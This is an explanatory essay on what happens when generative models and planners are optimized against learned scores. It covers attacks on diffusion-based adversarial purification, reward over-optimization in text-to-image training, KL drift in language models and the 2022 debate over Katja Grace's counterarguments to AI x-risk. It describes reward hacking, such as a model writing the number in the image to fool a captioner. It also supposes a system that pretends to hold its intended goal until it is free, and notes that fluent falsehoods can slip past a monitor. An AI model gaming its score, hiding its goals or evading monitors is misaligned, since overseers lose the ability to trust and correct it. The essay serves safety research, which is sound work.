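Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an image generator to find errors that people could describe. They altered the generator's internal activations to make a small picture, or patch, that would change a ResNet50's label when placed in many different photographs. They penalized total variation, and in some experiments also rewarded patches that looked realistic and did not resemble the target category.

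One patch from the generator made the network label bees as flies. It showed coloured circles, whereas a similar patch optimized pixel by pixel contained high-frequency patterns and no coherent objects. The circles suggested that the network associated the combination of a bee and colourful balls with the category "fly". The researchers tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence and the edited one as a fly with 97% confidence.

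As with the test of the stripe neuron, using real photographs rules out the generator as the source of the error. For comparison, pasting pictures of the target category into other photographs produced an average confidence in that category of only 0.24%, so the patches must do more than add an example of the target.

The researchers printed the ten most effective of 100 disguised patches and photographed them beside nine everyday objects. The network's average confidence in the target category was 31%, more than half its average for the digital versions, so the errors do not depend on exact pixel values.

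They give little evidence of how common such errors are. They tried no more than ten real objects for most pairs of categories and showed the six of 50 photographs in which the pasted object raised the target confidence most. A bee with a traffic light in front of it is also an unusual scene, so the whole photograph may be far from anything in the training data even though each part is natural.

### How realistic errors differ from unrealistic ones

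An accurate classifier makes few mistakes on realistic images, because its test error is the share of those images that it gets wrong. Test error doesn't limit mistakes off the manifold, which is why Stutz and colleagues could find pixel-level errors much more easily than errors on realistic images.

Realistic errors usually involve larger pixel changes than ordinary adversarial examples do. Taking the collar off a pullover, for instance, replaces a whole patch of the picture. The larger change is often easier to interpret, since a person can name the collar or the coloured balls and check whether they matter. This is not always possible, because a misclassified point on one of the two spheres has no other feature that distinguishes it from its neighbours.

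More training data, or training on realistic images that the classifier gets wrong, reduces its errors on realistic images. Confining the search to a generator's outputs removes many unrealistic adversarial inputs but does not correct those errors.

### Cleaning an input with a diffusion model

If ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold, moving every input back onto it before classification should remove them. Early defences of this kind used GANs. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the input, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to the classifier. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and photographs of celebrities, DiffPure was much more robust than earlier defences. According to the paper, the process is slow and cannot correct distorted colours.

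The earlier example, with a natural variance of 1 for the coarse pattern and 0.0001 for the fine one, shows what purification can remove. Suppose the purifier mixes in noise at a level of ᾱ = 0.9, which amounts to a noise variance of 0.11 for each pattern once the image is back at its original strength. If the patterns follow bell curves, the best estimate of each original amount is the noisy amount multiplied by

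natural variance / (natural variance + noise variance)

The denoiser keeps 90% of an attacker's change to the coarse pattern but only 0.09% of a change to the fine one. The coarse change survives because it is plausible under the denoiser's prior.

More noise would also suppress coarse changes, but it would destroy the picture's content. *DiffAttack* (2023) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images fell as the noise increased, but purifiers that added only a little noise were easy to attack, so a moderate amount gave the best robustness.

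### Attacks on the purifier itself

Testing a purifier properly is difficult because a strong test needs gradients through the classifier and every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Many early tests used approximations instead, and *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient for this reason. In the same year, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributed most of the apparent robustness to randomness. The purifier draws new noise each time, so an attacker cannot know which calculation to target. In a test without this advantage, the models could not remove adversarial changes.

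Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, challenged the idea of projection. The diffusion model is itself a neural network whose output depends on its input. They argue that when an attacker uses accurate gradients through the whole system, the changes to the input act mainly on the diffusion model and steer it toward images that the classifier gets wrong. The attack leaves the model's weights fixed, unlike training a generative model toward a score. Their theorem identifies what the attack optimizes but not how far the purified image can move, so only experiments can show how large the effect is.

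They attribute earlier, more favourable results to errors in the gradient calculations and to tests that purified each attacked image only once. Suppose an attacked image has a 10% chance of being misclassified each time it is purified. The defence will usually pass a single trial, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A majority vote over 11 purified copies would fail only about 0.03% of the time, if the chance for each copy stays at 10%.

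The results came in two versions of the paper:

| Test | Robust accuracy of purification |
|---|---|
| One purification per image (2024 version) | below 21% |
| Several purifications, any error counts (2025 version) | below 17.19% |
| Majority vote, standard pixel attacks | partial robustness |
| Majority vote, smooth changes spread over many pixels | about 0% |

The last row fits the example above, in which a denoiser removes fine changes and keeps coarse ones. Kassis and colleagues say that coarse changes can be somewhat larger than the usual limits allow and still escape notice, so the figures do not all describe attacks of the same size. They also set aside defences with a mathematical guarantee, whose robustness holds only for small changes and requires thousands of purifications per image.

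Later work supports much of this diagnosis. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that when an input is changed slightly, purifiers rarely restore the response to the original image and more often smooth the change into a consistent direction. Diffusion purifiers also altered clean images more than blurring or JPEG compression did. This helps explain why tests that treated the purifier as leaving the image unchanged were fairly effective against those simple filters but much weaker against diffusion models.

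In response, *TARO* (May 2026) proposes a purifier that optimizes the cleaned image at several noise levels. In its CIFAR-10 tests, two standard purifiers had 0.0% robust accuracy against the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, which confirms the earlier result. TARO remained substantially more robust, including against images made to defeat one of the standard purifiers. TARO's own developers ran these tests. Earlier purifiers also looked robust until someone tested them with better gradients, and the TARO tests averaged each gradient over 20 random purifications, while Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 on the same dataset.

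## What happens when generative models are optimized toward a score

An attack on a purifier changes the input but not the diffusion model's weights. Developers who want a generative model to produce higher-scoring outputs can also change the model in several ways. The table lists these methods from least to most interference.

| Method | What stays fixed | What changes | What limits the change |
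|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best of n samples | the weights and the sampling procedure | only which sample is kept | no output becomes more than n times as likely |
| Searching the generator's inputs | the weights | the latent code or starting noise | a penalty or bound on the code |
| Guiding the sampling | the weights | each denoising step | the guidance scale |
| Training on the score | the network that computes the score | the generator's weights | the length of training and any added penalty |

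Each method can fail in two ways. The outputs may stop looking natural, for example by turning into static. Or they may look natural and score well but miss what the developers wanted, as when a picture of eight turtles gets a high score for showing six. These failures need different remedies, and fixing the first may do nothing about the second.

### Keeping the best of several samples

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. The score was Human Preference Score v2 (HPS), a network trained on people's choices between pairs of generated images. One baseline generated 16 images for each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Another kept the weights fixed and optimized the starting noise for each image, which is slow. The best version of their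 method, which changes the weights, scored higher than both.

Best-of-16 stays close to the base distribution. Its KL divergence is at most about 1.8 nats, by the bound given earlier for best-of-n, so it will almost never return an image that the model hardly ever makes. But it does little to prevent mistakes that look natural. If 5% of the model's ordinary images have a flaw that the score wrongly rewards above everything else, a set of 16 will contain at least one of them 56% of the time, and best-of-16 will then return one.

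### Designs from an inverted score

Engineers often have records of past designs and their measured scores but no formula for the score. They can train a network to predict the score from the design and then optimize a new design against that network, but this usually works poorly, for two reasons given by Kumar and Levine (2019) in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*. The network is accurate only near the designs it trained on, so the optimizer quickly finds an input whose predicted score is far too high. And if the valid designs lie on a thin manifold, as natural images do, most of the inputs the optimizer can reach are not valid designs.

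Their model inversion networks (MINs) learn the relationship in reverse. A GAN learns to turn a requested score y and a random code z into a design G(y, z) that has that score. The training gives more weight to high-scoring examples, but less to scores that appear only a few times in the data. Kumar and Levine then freeze the GAN and search for the best y and z:

maximize f(G(y, z)), subject to |y − f(G(y, z))| ≤ ε₁ and log p(z) > ε₂

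Here f is a separate network that predicts a design's score. The first condition requires the two networks to agree, and the second keeps z from becoming too improbable. For example, suppose the best recorded design scores 10. If the search requests a score of 12 and f rates the resulting design at 11.9, the design is acceptable. If the search requests 30 and f rates the result at 14, the request has probably gone beyond what the GAN learned, and the search rejects the design.

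In one test, Kumar and Levine tried to generate a handwritten digit with the thickest possible strokes. The MIN's images had thick strokes and still looked like digits. Optimizing the pixels directly against a prediction network often filled in pixels that belonged to no digit. The MIN also sometimes produced invalid images when Kumar and Levine left out the search over y and z and requested the highest score in the data.

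In another test, the researchers searched for the youngest possible face. They trained one model only on faces older than 15 and another only on faces older than 25, and 13 people judged the results by comparing pairs of faces. The first model's faces looked 13.6 years old on average and the youngest looked 12.2, while the second model's averaged 26.2 and the youngest looked 23.9. Each model went less than three years below its training range, and the second did so only in its best image. A generator that keeps the search near familiar examples also limits how far the search can improve on them.

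For proteins, the aim was to maximize fluorescence. The best MIN design scored 3.42, against 3.36 for the strongest earlier method and about 3.25 for one that optimized against a prediction network. These differences are small, and the methods scored proteins during the search with trained prediction models, which Kumar and Levine describe as inaccurate, especially for proteins outside the starting data. A valid protein could therefore score well without glowing unusually brightly.

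### Plans sampled from a diffusion model

The same problem arises in planning, where a planner chooses a sequence of actions, such as the forces a robot applies to its joints, to earn the highest total reward. Without an exact model of the environment, researchers commonly train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then use an optimizer to search for the actions with the best predicted outcome. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, argue that the resulting plans "often look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". They cite earlier studies for this claim and do not measure it themselves. As with image classifiers, the optimizer can exploit the network's errors. If the network wrongly predicts that some odd movement carries a robot through a wall, a strong optimizer is likely to find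 that movement.

Their alternative, Diffuser, trains a diffusion model on whole recorded trajectories. It treats a plan as a grid of numbers with one column for each moment, which holds the state and the action at that moment. A second network J learns to predict the total reward of a noisy plan. To choose an action, the system works as follows:

1. It fills the grid with random noise.
2. The diffusion model estimates a slightly less noisy plan, μ.
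3. The computer moves μ along the gradient of the predicted reward and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. It resets the first state in the plan to the actual current state.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the plan is clean, carries out the first action and plans again.

In symbols, step 3 draws the next version of the plan τ from

N(μ + αΣ∇J(μ), Σ)

where Σ is the variance of the noise and α sets the strength of the guidance. This is classifier guidance with a reward in place of a class. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and only the plan changes. The procedure approximately samples from the base distribution tilted by the exponential of the total reward.

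In the two-pattern example, such a tilt removes the fine noise that plain gradient ascent would produce, but it can still push the coarse pattern far outside its natural range. The score was c + 5f, and across natural examples the coarse amount c had a variance of 1 and the fine amount f a variance of 0.0001. If both follow bell curves, tilting by exp(β × score) raises the average of c by β and the average of f by only 0.0005β. But β has no upper limit. At β = 10, the typical value of c is ten standard deviations above its natural average, and the sample is as unnatural in its coarse structure as the noise images are in their fine structure.

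Janner and colleagues tested Diffuser on three groups of tasks. In the block tasks, a score of 100 means a perfectly completed stack, and in the mazes, a score above 100 means the method did better than a reference expert. They compared Diffuser with methods including IQL and CQL, which learn from recorded data without planning, and MPPI, a conventional optimizer.

| Task | Diffuser | Comparison methods |
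|---|---|---|
| Mazes with a fixed goal | 119.5 | IQL 47.0, MPPI 16.2, CQL 7.7 |
| Mazes with a changing goal | 129.4 | MPPI 21.5, IQL 16.9 |
| Stacking blocks | 54.4 | CQL 8.1, BCQ 0.0 |
| Simulated walking and running | 77.5 | Trajectory Transformer 78.9, CQL 77.6, IQL 77.0 |

Diffuser made its largest gains in the mazes, where it followed no reward gradient. Given a fixed start and goal, it filled in the path between them, much as diffusion models fill in a missing part of a photograph. MPPI had the true rules of the maze, so its low score reflects the difficulty of long-range planning, not errors in a learned model. In the walking and running tasks, Diffuser followed a learned reward and did only about as well as the best earlier methods.

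More direct evidence comes from an experiment that used the trained Diffuser only to predict outcomes and let a conventional optimizer such as MPPI search for the actions. This combination performed no better than random, although sampling from the same model could produce good plans. Plan quality therefore depends on the search method as well as the model's accuracy.

Sampling from a learned distribution can also produce unfamiliar behaviour. After training only on straight-line paths, Diffuser also produced V-shaped ones by joining two straight segments. This flexibility is useful, but it means a plan can be new as a whole even if every short stretch resembles the data.

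### Training an image generator on a score

Guidance starts from the same frozen model every time, whereas training on a score changes the model, so each round starts from the model the previous round produced.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat the denoising steps as a series of decisions. The model generates an image in 50 steps, a separate program scores the finished image, and the update follows

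average of [ r(x₀) × Σ ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t) ]

where r(x₀) is the score of the finished image x₀, the sum runs over the denoising steps, and the gradient is with respect to the model's weights. In practice, the researchers first subtract the average score for the same prompt. The update then makes the steps that led to better-than-average images more likely and the others less likely. The text encoder, the image decoder and the scoring program stay fixed. The method, called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), needs only the value of the score and not its gradient.

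Black and colleagues compared DDPO with guidance, scoring images with a network that predicts how people would rate their beauty from 1 to 10. For the prompt "wolf", the average score was 5.95 for the original model, 6.14 with guidance and 6.63 after DDPO training. Guidance took almost two minutes per image, and the trained model took four seconds. The comparison used one prompt and 50 images per method, and guidance used settings recommended for a different task, so stronger guidance might have narrowed the gap. The result fits the table at the start of this section, where training does the least to keep images close to the original distribution.

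They also tested a simpler kind of training that keeps high-scoring samples and retrains the model on them. One version weights each sample by exp(β × score), so a model that learned the weighted samples perfectly would be an exponential tilt of the previous one. The other discards the lowest-scoring 90% of samples, which makes it a repeated quantilizer. As a simplified example of the effect of repetition, suppose images vary only in how vivid their colours are, vividness follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score rises with vividness. Each round keeps the most vivid tenth of the images and fits a new bell curve to them.

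| Round | Average vividness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 2.95 | 0.01 |

After five rounds, the images are much more vivid than usual, and nearly all of them are alike. Rounds after the first don't use the original distribution unless the developers add a penalty based on it.

### The first over-optimized images

Black and colleagues chose not to study over-optimization in detail, but their appendix shows both kinds of failure. In one run, the score was the image's file size after JPEG compression. The model first added sharp edges and fine texture, which are hard to compress, and eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. Although the model was trained on real pictures, its final images resembled those produced by an unrestrained search over pixels.

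The score in that run rewarded images that were hard to compress, as noise is, so the images scored high without fooling any network. A more accurate score would not have changed the result. Only a penalty for moving away from natural images, or stopping earlier, could have helped.

The other failure involved a prompt that asked for a certain number of animals. LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, captioned each picture, and the score measured how well the caption matched the prompt. The diffusion model learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The turtles are still recognizable, so a test for static would pass the image. The error lies in how LLaVA reads images that contain writing.

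Training for a match between picture and prompt also unintentionally made nearly all the pictures more like cartoons or artwork. The researchers suggest that pictures of animals riding bikes or playing chess were mostly illustrations in the original training data, or that LLaVA recognizes simple cartoons more easily. If the first explanation is right, the pictures moved toward a familiar part of the base distribution.

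Clark and colleagues sped up the optimization by using the gradient of the score. They backpropagated from the score through the denoising steps into a small set of added weights, leaving the original weights unchanged. Backpropagating through only the last step worked better than going through all 50, because gradients tended to explode over many steps. When the score was the predicted beauty rating, the method was more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. The images improved at first, but the model eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time, losing variety as in the vividness example.

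They also trained the model to fool a ResNet-50 classifier. Given the prompt "mouse", for example, the model had to produce an image that the classifier would label "cat". The images showed animals with mostly unchanged shapes but cat-like textures. This resembles feature visualization because the training raised one class score through a generator. The images were readable and showed that this classifier relies heavily on texture, but they failed as pictures of cats, which is what a high "cat" score is supposed to indicate.

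Some errors were harder to notice. A model trained on several preference scores almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original model did less than half the time. But it sometimes added rich detail when the prompt called for a simple style, because the scores generally favoured detailed images.

### Ways of holding the model back

Black and colleagues handled over-optimization by looking at each model's images and choosing the last saved version before the images began to deteriorate. This works when a person can see the damage, but it is less reliable for mistakes that look natural.

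They also trained a model on one preference score with four prompts and tracked a separate beauty rating that was not used in training. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the beauty rating began to fall within 25,000 scored images. A second score can reveal damage that the first one misses, provided that the two do not share the same weakness.

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of check into a general measure called cross-reward generalization. They take a continual decline in scores that were not used in training as a sign of over-optimization. One cause they suggest is that the usual methods score only the finished image, not the intermediate denoising steps. They therefore train a small extra network, the critic, to estimate a reward at every step, and update the diffusion model one step at a time.

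The other suggested cause is that the critic fits the earliest training samples too closely. Earlier work on reinforcement learning treated inactive neurons as a defect and reset them to restore a network's ability to learn. In their setting, Zhang and colleagues found that inactive neurons seemed to protect against over-optimization, so they periodically reset the active ones instead. They report a better balance between training speed and cross-reward generalization than earlier methods. But their measure of cross-reward generalization depends on the scores they chose, and a model could do well on all of those scores by exploiting a weakness they share.

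Clark and colleagues preferred to weaken the change after training. The original weights W and the learned change C are separate, so a developer can run the model with weights

W + αC

and choose any α between 0 and 1. At 0, the model is the original one, and at 1 it is the fully trained one. Values in between gave images that varied smoothly between the two. The researchers also tried stopping early and adding a KL penalty, and found that this scaling worked best. It offers a convenient way to undo some of the optimization, but someone still has to decide how much to undo, and that decision needs a better judge than the score itself.

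According to Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning is less prone to over-optimization than methods that use the gradient of the score, although it needs more samples. This may be because DDPO can reinforce only images that the current model generates, whereas a gradient points directly toward the score network's errors. This protection fades as the model changes, since images that were once very rare can become common enough to be generated.

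### Artifacts in newer text-to-image training

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied these failures more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece much as a language model writes text, for about 3,000 steps on each of several scores:

- HPS, the human preference score that Clark and colleagues also used
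- an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a language model that can read images and judges whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and the object detector together

Optimizing toward each score mainly improved the measures most like it. HPS raised the beauty ratings but worsened the match between objects and prompt, and the measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The object detector and ORM improved the match but lowered the preference and beauty scores. HPS also led to glaring, over-saturated colours, while the other two led to simple scenes with a few central objects and little variety.

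All four set-ups also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Small areas of these images look realistic rather than like static, but the parts fit together incorrectly, as in early feature visualizations that repeated pieces of an object across the image.

To find out why the scores allowed this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair for the same prompt, with such an error in only one of the two. HPS scored the image without the error higher in only 108 pairs, which is close to chance. The predicted beauty rating favored that image in 84. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because a distorted object is still detectable. Training could therefore make these errors more common without lowering the scores.

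They then built another score for this defect. It asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probabilities of the two possible answers:

artifact score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. The new score identified the better image in 161 of the 202 pairs. The table shows the results when Hong and colleagues added this score to the training of the larger, 7-billion-weight Janus-Pro model. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the images, and higher values are better.

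| Training score | Realism | Beauty | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Object detector | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| ORM | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| HPS + detector | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| HPS + artifact score | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| HPS + detector + artifact score | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Training on HPS alone made the images prettier and less realistic. Combining HPS with the detector avoided the loss of realism, and adding the artifact score raised realism well above the original model's, though the images lost some beauty.

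The evidence of damage is more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests. Realism fell below the original level with only two of the scores, HPS and the detector. In a smaller model with 1 billion weights, realism rose with every score they tried, from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48. The smaller model's original images were much less realistic, so training had more room to improve them. GPT-4o might also overlook some of the same structural errors, in which case the realism figures would understate the damage.

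The artifact score corrects a defect that people had already noticed and labelled. Hong and colleagues always used it together with other scores, so their results do not show how well it would work if a model were trained on it alone. The score is the output of a neural network, and a long enough search might find images with obvious errors that the network fails to flag.

### Drift in language models

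Developers similarly train language models on learned scores. Black and colleagues cite 2022 work by Leo Gao and colleagues on how such training can raise the score while moving a model too far from its original distribution to be useful. Gao and colleagues also suggested that the usual remedies, including a KL penalty, may have the same effect as stopping training early.

For text, the KL divergence from the original model is the sum of the average divergences at each token, which makes a single total hard to interpret. Suppose the original model faces an even choice between two words at every position in a 500-token answer. If training shifts each choice to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02 nats per token and 10 nats in all, and a reader would probably notice only a slight change of style. If training instead takes a strange phrase that the original model uses in one answer out of 22,000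 and makes the model use it in every answer, changing nothing else, the divergence is also 10 nats, but every reader will see that something is wrong.

As with the freak output in the tilting example, the strange phrase comes to dominate the model's answers if it raises the score by more than the penalty. At 0.1 points per nat, the penalty for using the phrase in every answer is 1 point.

The penalty for a fluent mistake is much smaller. If 5% of the original model's answers to a question contain a confident falsehood that the scoring network rates highly, giving such an answer every time adds ln 20, or about 3 nats, of divergence from the original model, for which the same penalty deducts 0.3 points. A smaller error in the score is therefore enough to make the falsehood the usual answer, and a monitor that looks for improbable text would not flag any single reply.

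## The argument that a generative policy avoids extreme outputs

Training on a learned score can turn a rare mistake into a model's usual answer. Yet generative models imitate their training data very well, and some writers take that as a reason to worry less about advanced AI. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made this case in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which lists gaps she sees in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival.

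That argument includes the claim that human values are fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had argued that a powerful system could produce a worthless future if its goals left out just one part of what people care about. In his example, a system that valued good experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the future with repeats of one perfect moment.

Grace replies that omitting a component is a different error from learning it slightly wrong. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but networks trained on photographs don't leave out noses. She shows eight unselected faces from a website of generated portraits, and none has an obvious defect, though she once saw a face there made of neon green goo. In her view, a person who tries to write down human values from memory can leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory can leave out the nose.

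Omitting something valuable from a system's goal can be much worse than weighting it slightly wrong. Suppose the value of a future is √(joy × variety), and a system divides one unit of resources between the two. An even split is best and gives a value of 0.5. If the system has learned slightly wrong weights and puts 55% into joy, the value is 0.497, a loss of about half a percent. If its goal omits variety, it puts everything into joy and the value is 0.

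Grace uses d for the distance between a trained system's goals and human goals, and expects more data to shrink it. She says d could be larger because a finite set of examples never determines a goal exactly, or because training accidentally produces a system that pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to pursue another. With such a system, d could be arbitrarily large. If developers avoid such systems, she finds it plausible that d is very small.

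### The maximally face-like image

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied on Twitter in 2022: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human".

Readers disagreed about what this image would be. It could be the densest point of a face generator's latent distribution, which gives an ordinary face, as the all-zeros code does in StyleGAN2. Or it could be the image that a face-detecting network scores highest, though an unconstrained search for that image usually produces noise. Those who sided with Soares meant the highest-scoring image. They argued that a system with a goal uses its learned values to choose among options, and that a person who wants an excellent essay cares about which essay scores highest for quality, regardless of its probability.

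On this view, the analogy compares two different kinds of function. A face generator turns random numbers into typical faces, while a value function rates predicted futures and is useful only if something searches for futures with high ratings. The value function therefore has to stay accurate under search, which is much harder than being accurate on typical cases. The learned weights in the calculation above were slightly wrong everywhere, but the critics worry about a function that is almost exactly right on ordinary futures and very wrong on a few strange ones, because a strong search will end at the strange ones.

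Ege Erdil, one of the critics in 2022, also objected to describing the difference between two sets of values by a single number. He argued that two sets of values that differ at all will differ greatly in some possible world. If d measures how much a person would lose if someone else's values fully determined the future, he expected d to be very large even between two people.

Supporters of the analogy answered that Grace was arguing that learned models don't leave out important features, and had never claimed that face detectors withstand attack. One supporter also doubted that making AI systems pursue the intended goals requires a score that can withstand an arbitrarily capable adversary.

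Other critics thought the analogy missed the problem, because a very capable system would learn human values much as it learns chemistry and might still pursue something else. Supporters replied that in the late 2000s it was far from obvious that AI could learn such complicated things before it became dangerous, so the success of learning does remove one reason for worry. But drawing faces accurately doesn't show what a system will do with what it has learned.

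### From faces to plans

Supporters then extended the analogy from faces to actions. They pointed to planners like Diffuser, which combine a generative model of whole plans with a network that rates them (the evaluator). Such a system aims to sample from

P(plan | goal) ∝ P(plan) · P(goal | plan)

The generative model supplies P(plan), and the evaluator supplies P(goal | plan). If this works, Soares's test doesn't apply, since nothing in the system looks for the plan with the highest rating. The argument needs four premises:

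1. Extreme failures come from leaving the learned distribution.
2. A generative policy samples from that distribution, given a goal.
3. The policy stays there as developers apply more optimization and build more capable systems.
4. The outputs inside the distribution are acceptable.

### Failures outside the learned distribution

Unrestrained feature visualization produces noise images, which fit well with the premise that extreme failures come from leaving the distribution. Erdil pointed to the same failure in protein design, and Kumar and Levine built their inverted networks to avoid it.

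The premise is false if it is meant to apply to every serious failure. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the two spheres from which their data were drawn, and Song and colleagues generated digits that most people read correctly but classifiers misread. A search can reach such errors without leaving the distribution.

One supporter argued that off-distribution failures are harmless for a planner because the equivalent of a grotesque face is an unrealistic plan, which simply fails. This is reasonable when failure does little damage, as when a simulated robot falls over. But if the model mistakes a wall for open space and plans to drive through it, the vehicle will crash.

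### Sampling when there is a goal

Supporters of the argument are right that ordinary sampling doesn't maximize anything like face-likeness. However much computation developers use to sample from a trained diffusion model or to train it further, the images usually become more realistic. One supporter said Soares's objection applied to an older approach, gradient ascent on a classifier.

The critics accepted this argument for a model trained only on faces and run without guidance. But they said that once someone adds a goal, classifier guidance pushes the score upward and the base distribution only limits the increase, much as a KL penalty does for a language model. Both sides agreed that removing this limit produces nightmare images.

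The strength of the push depends on the goal and on the guidance scale. Rearranging the formula for P(plan | goal) gives

P(plan | goal) / P(plan) = P(goal | plan) / P(goal) ≤ 1 / P(goal)

If 1% of plans reach the goal, exact sampling makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was before, the same cap as a quantilizer that samples from the top 1%. A guidance scale above 1, which Dhariwal and Nichol needed to get good images from a model without category labels, can push plans past this cap. A very rare plan that the evaluator wrongly rates highly can then dominate the samples, as the freak output did under strong tilting.

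Real samplers only approximate this formula and may never find such a plan. But one supporter of the argument reported that giving the evaluator more weight in diffusion planners produces plans that are rated higher but are less realistic, while giving it less weight lowers the ratings. Developers therefore choose how closely a planner follows its learned distribution.

### The cost of staying typical

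The critics' main objection was that developers won't want to stay near the base distribution, because doing so limits quality. This limit is hard to see with faces, which are common in photographs. One critic predicted that if researchers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except those containing faces and then guided it toward faces, good faces would be very hard or impossible to get. The critic offered no experiment, but earlier results suggest the same. Kumar and Levine's face models reached ages less than three years below the youngest in their training data, and the Plug and Play generator produced poor images of giraffes, which weren't among its training categories.

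The critic argued that plans have the same problem, because many good futures would look strange from the present, and a planner whose plans must resemble past ones can't do anything very different from what people have already done. Erdil added that a system trained only to predict human actions might be faster and cheaper than people, but it would repeat their mistakes and wouldn't think of plans that no person would. Soares had also conceded on Twitter that narrow systems that don't optimize can exist, but dismissed them as irrelevant.

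Grace sees less pressure toward strong optimization. She imagines a system built from very many reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", that reliably tidies a house without searching for new ways to do it. Such a system has no tendency to find strange ways to achieve its objective. She also argues that if strong optimizers tend to cause damage when their goals are slightly wrong, their users will suffer some of that damage and prefer weaker ones. She expects more agency than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people, but she sees no reason to expect an extreme amount.

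Supporters had another answer to the concern about lost novelty. Besides training a planner on human behaviour, developers can retrain it on its own rollouts, which are simulated runs of its plans in a learned model of the world, so that its distribution gradually expands to include plans no person has tried.

Retraining answers the objection by moving the base distribution. The planner then stays close to its own earlier plans, and in the vividness example a few rounds of retraining moved it far from the original distribution. One supporter acknowledged that retraining increasingly biases plans toward the evaluator's goals, but thought developers could adjust for this.

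### Harder goals and false ratings

Capability also affects the evaluator's errors, because a more capable system gets harder goals. Suppose an evaluator gives a high rating to every plan that works and, by mistake, to one in a billion plans that don't. A planner that samples only from highly rated plans then fails at these rates:

| Share of base plans that reach the goal | Share of highly rated plans that fail |
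|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.9% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in every row. When the goal is easy, many plans succeed, so most of the high ratings are correct. When almost no plan reaches the goal, nearly all the high ratings are mistakes, and every one of those failed plans could be an ordinary sample from the base model.

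Retraining the planner in stages helps only if the evaluator improves along with it. Say the developers reach the one-in-a-trillion goal in four rounds. In each round they keep the highly rated plans, which are the best thousandth, and retrain the planner on them. If the evaluator keeps the same errors, the useless plans that got high ratings at the start survive every round, and their share grows from one in a million to 0.1%, then 50%, then 99.9%. If the developers instead find and remove 99.9% of these useless plans after each round, their share is one in a million at the end of every round.

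Supporters of the argument called the assumption of a fixed evaluator a strawman, since developers can retrain the evaluator as the planner improves. They were also encouraged that classifiers outperformed people at recognizing images long before generators could draw realistic ones, which suggests that judging plans will be easier than producing them.

That history gives less support than it appears to. The classifiers outperformed people on natural photographs, and in 2014 the same kind of classifier labeled static with high confidence. A classifier can beat people on photographs without handling static, but an evaluator under heavy optimization will receive inputs as unfamiliar to it as static was to the classifiers.

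Training a GAN shows what the supporters' remedy can do and what it requires. The generator and the network that judges it improve together because developers keep supplying real photographs for comparison. Erdil pointed out that if developers freeze the judge and keep training the generator, the generator eventually learns only to exploit some defect in the judge, producing images people can see are wrong. Another critic of the argument applied this to reinforcement learning, where one network chooses actions and a second, the critic network, estimates how good they are. When people stop supplying correct ratings, the critic network stops improving, and further training of the first network can produce behaviour that exploits it.

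Supporters would correct the system's mistakes before release by running it in an isolated simulation where they do no harm. The difficulty then becomes building a simulation realistic enough to bring out the same mistakes.

### Making the evaluator withstand a search

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack Davis grants the point about noses and adds an example from text. Language models learned the fixed order in which English speakers put adjectives, although nobody programmed it. But he warns that a function that judges actions correctly almost every time on natural inputs is unsafe if it drives an enormous search for unnatural ones.

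He then asks whether training can remove such errors. The main method, adversarial training, has the objective

minimize over the weights: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

For each training image x with label y, the computer first searches for the change δ, up to a size ε, that most worsens the network's answer. It then updates the weights so that the network answers correctly on the changed image. Davis describes a digit classifier that Madry and colleagues trained this way. Its accuracy stayed high until the changes were large enough for a person to see their effect, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4.

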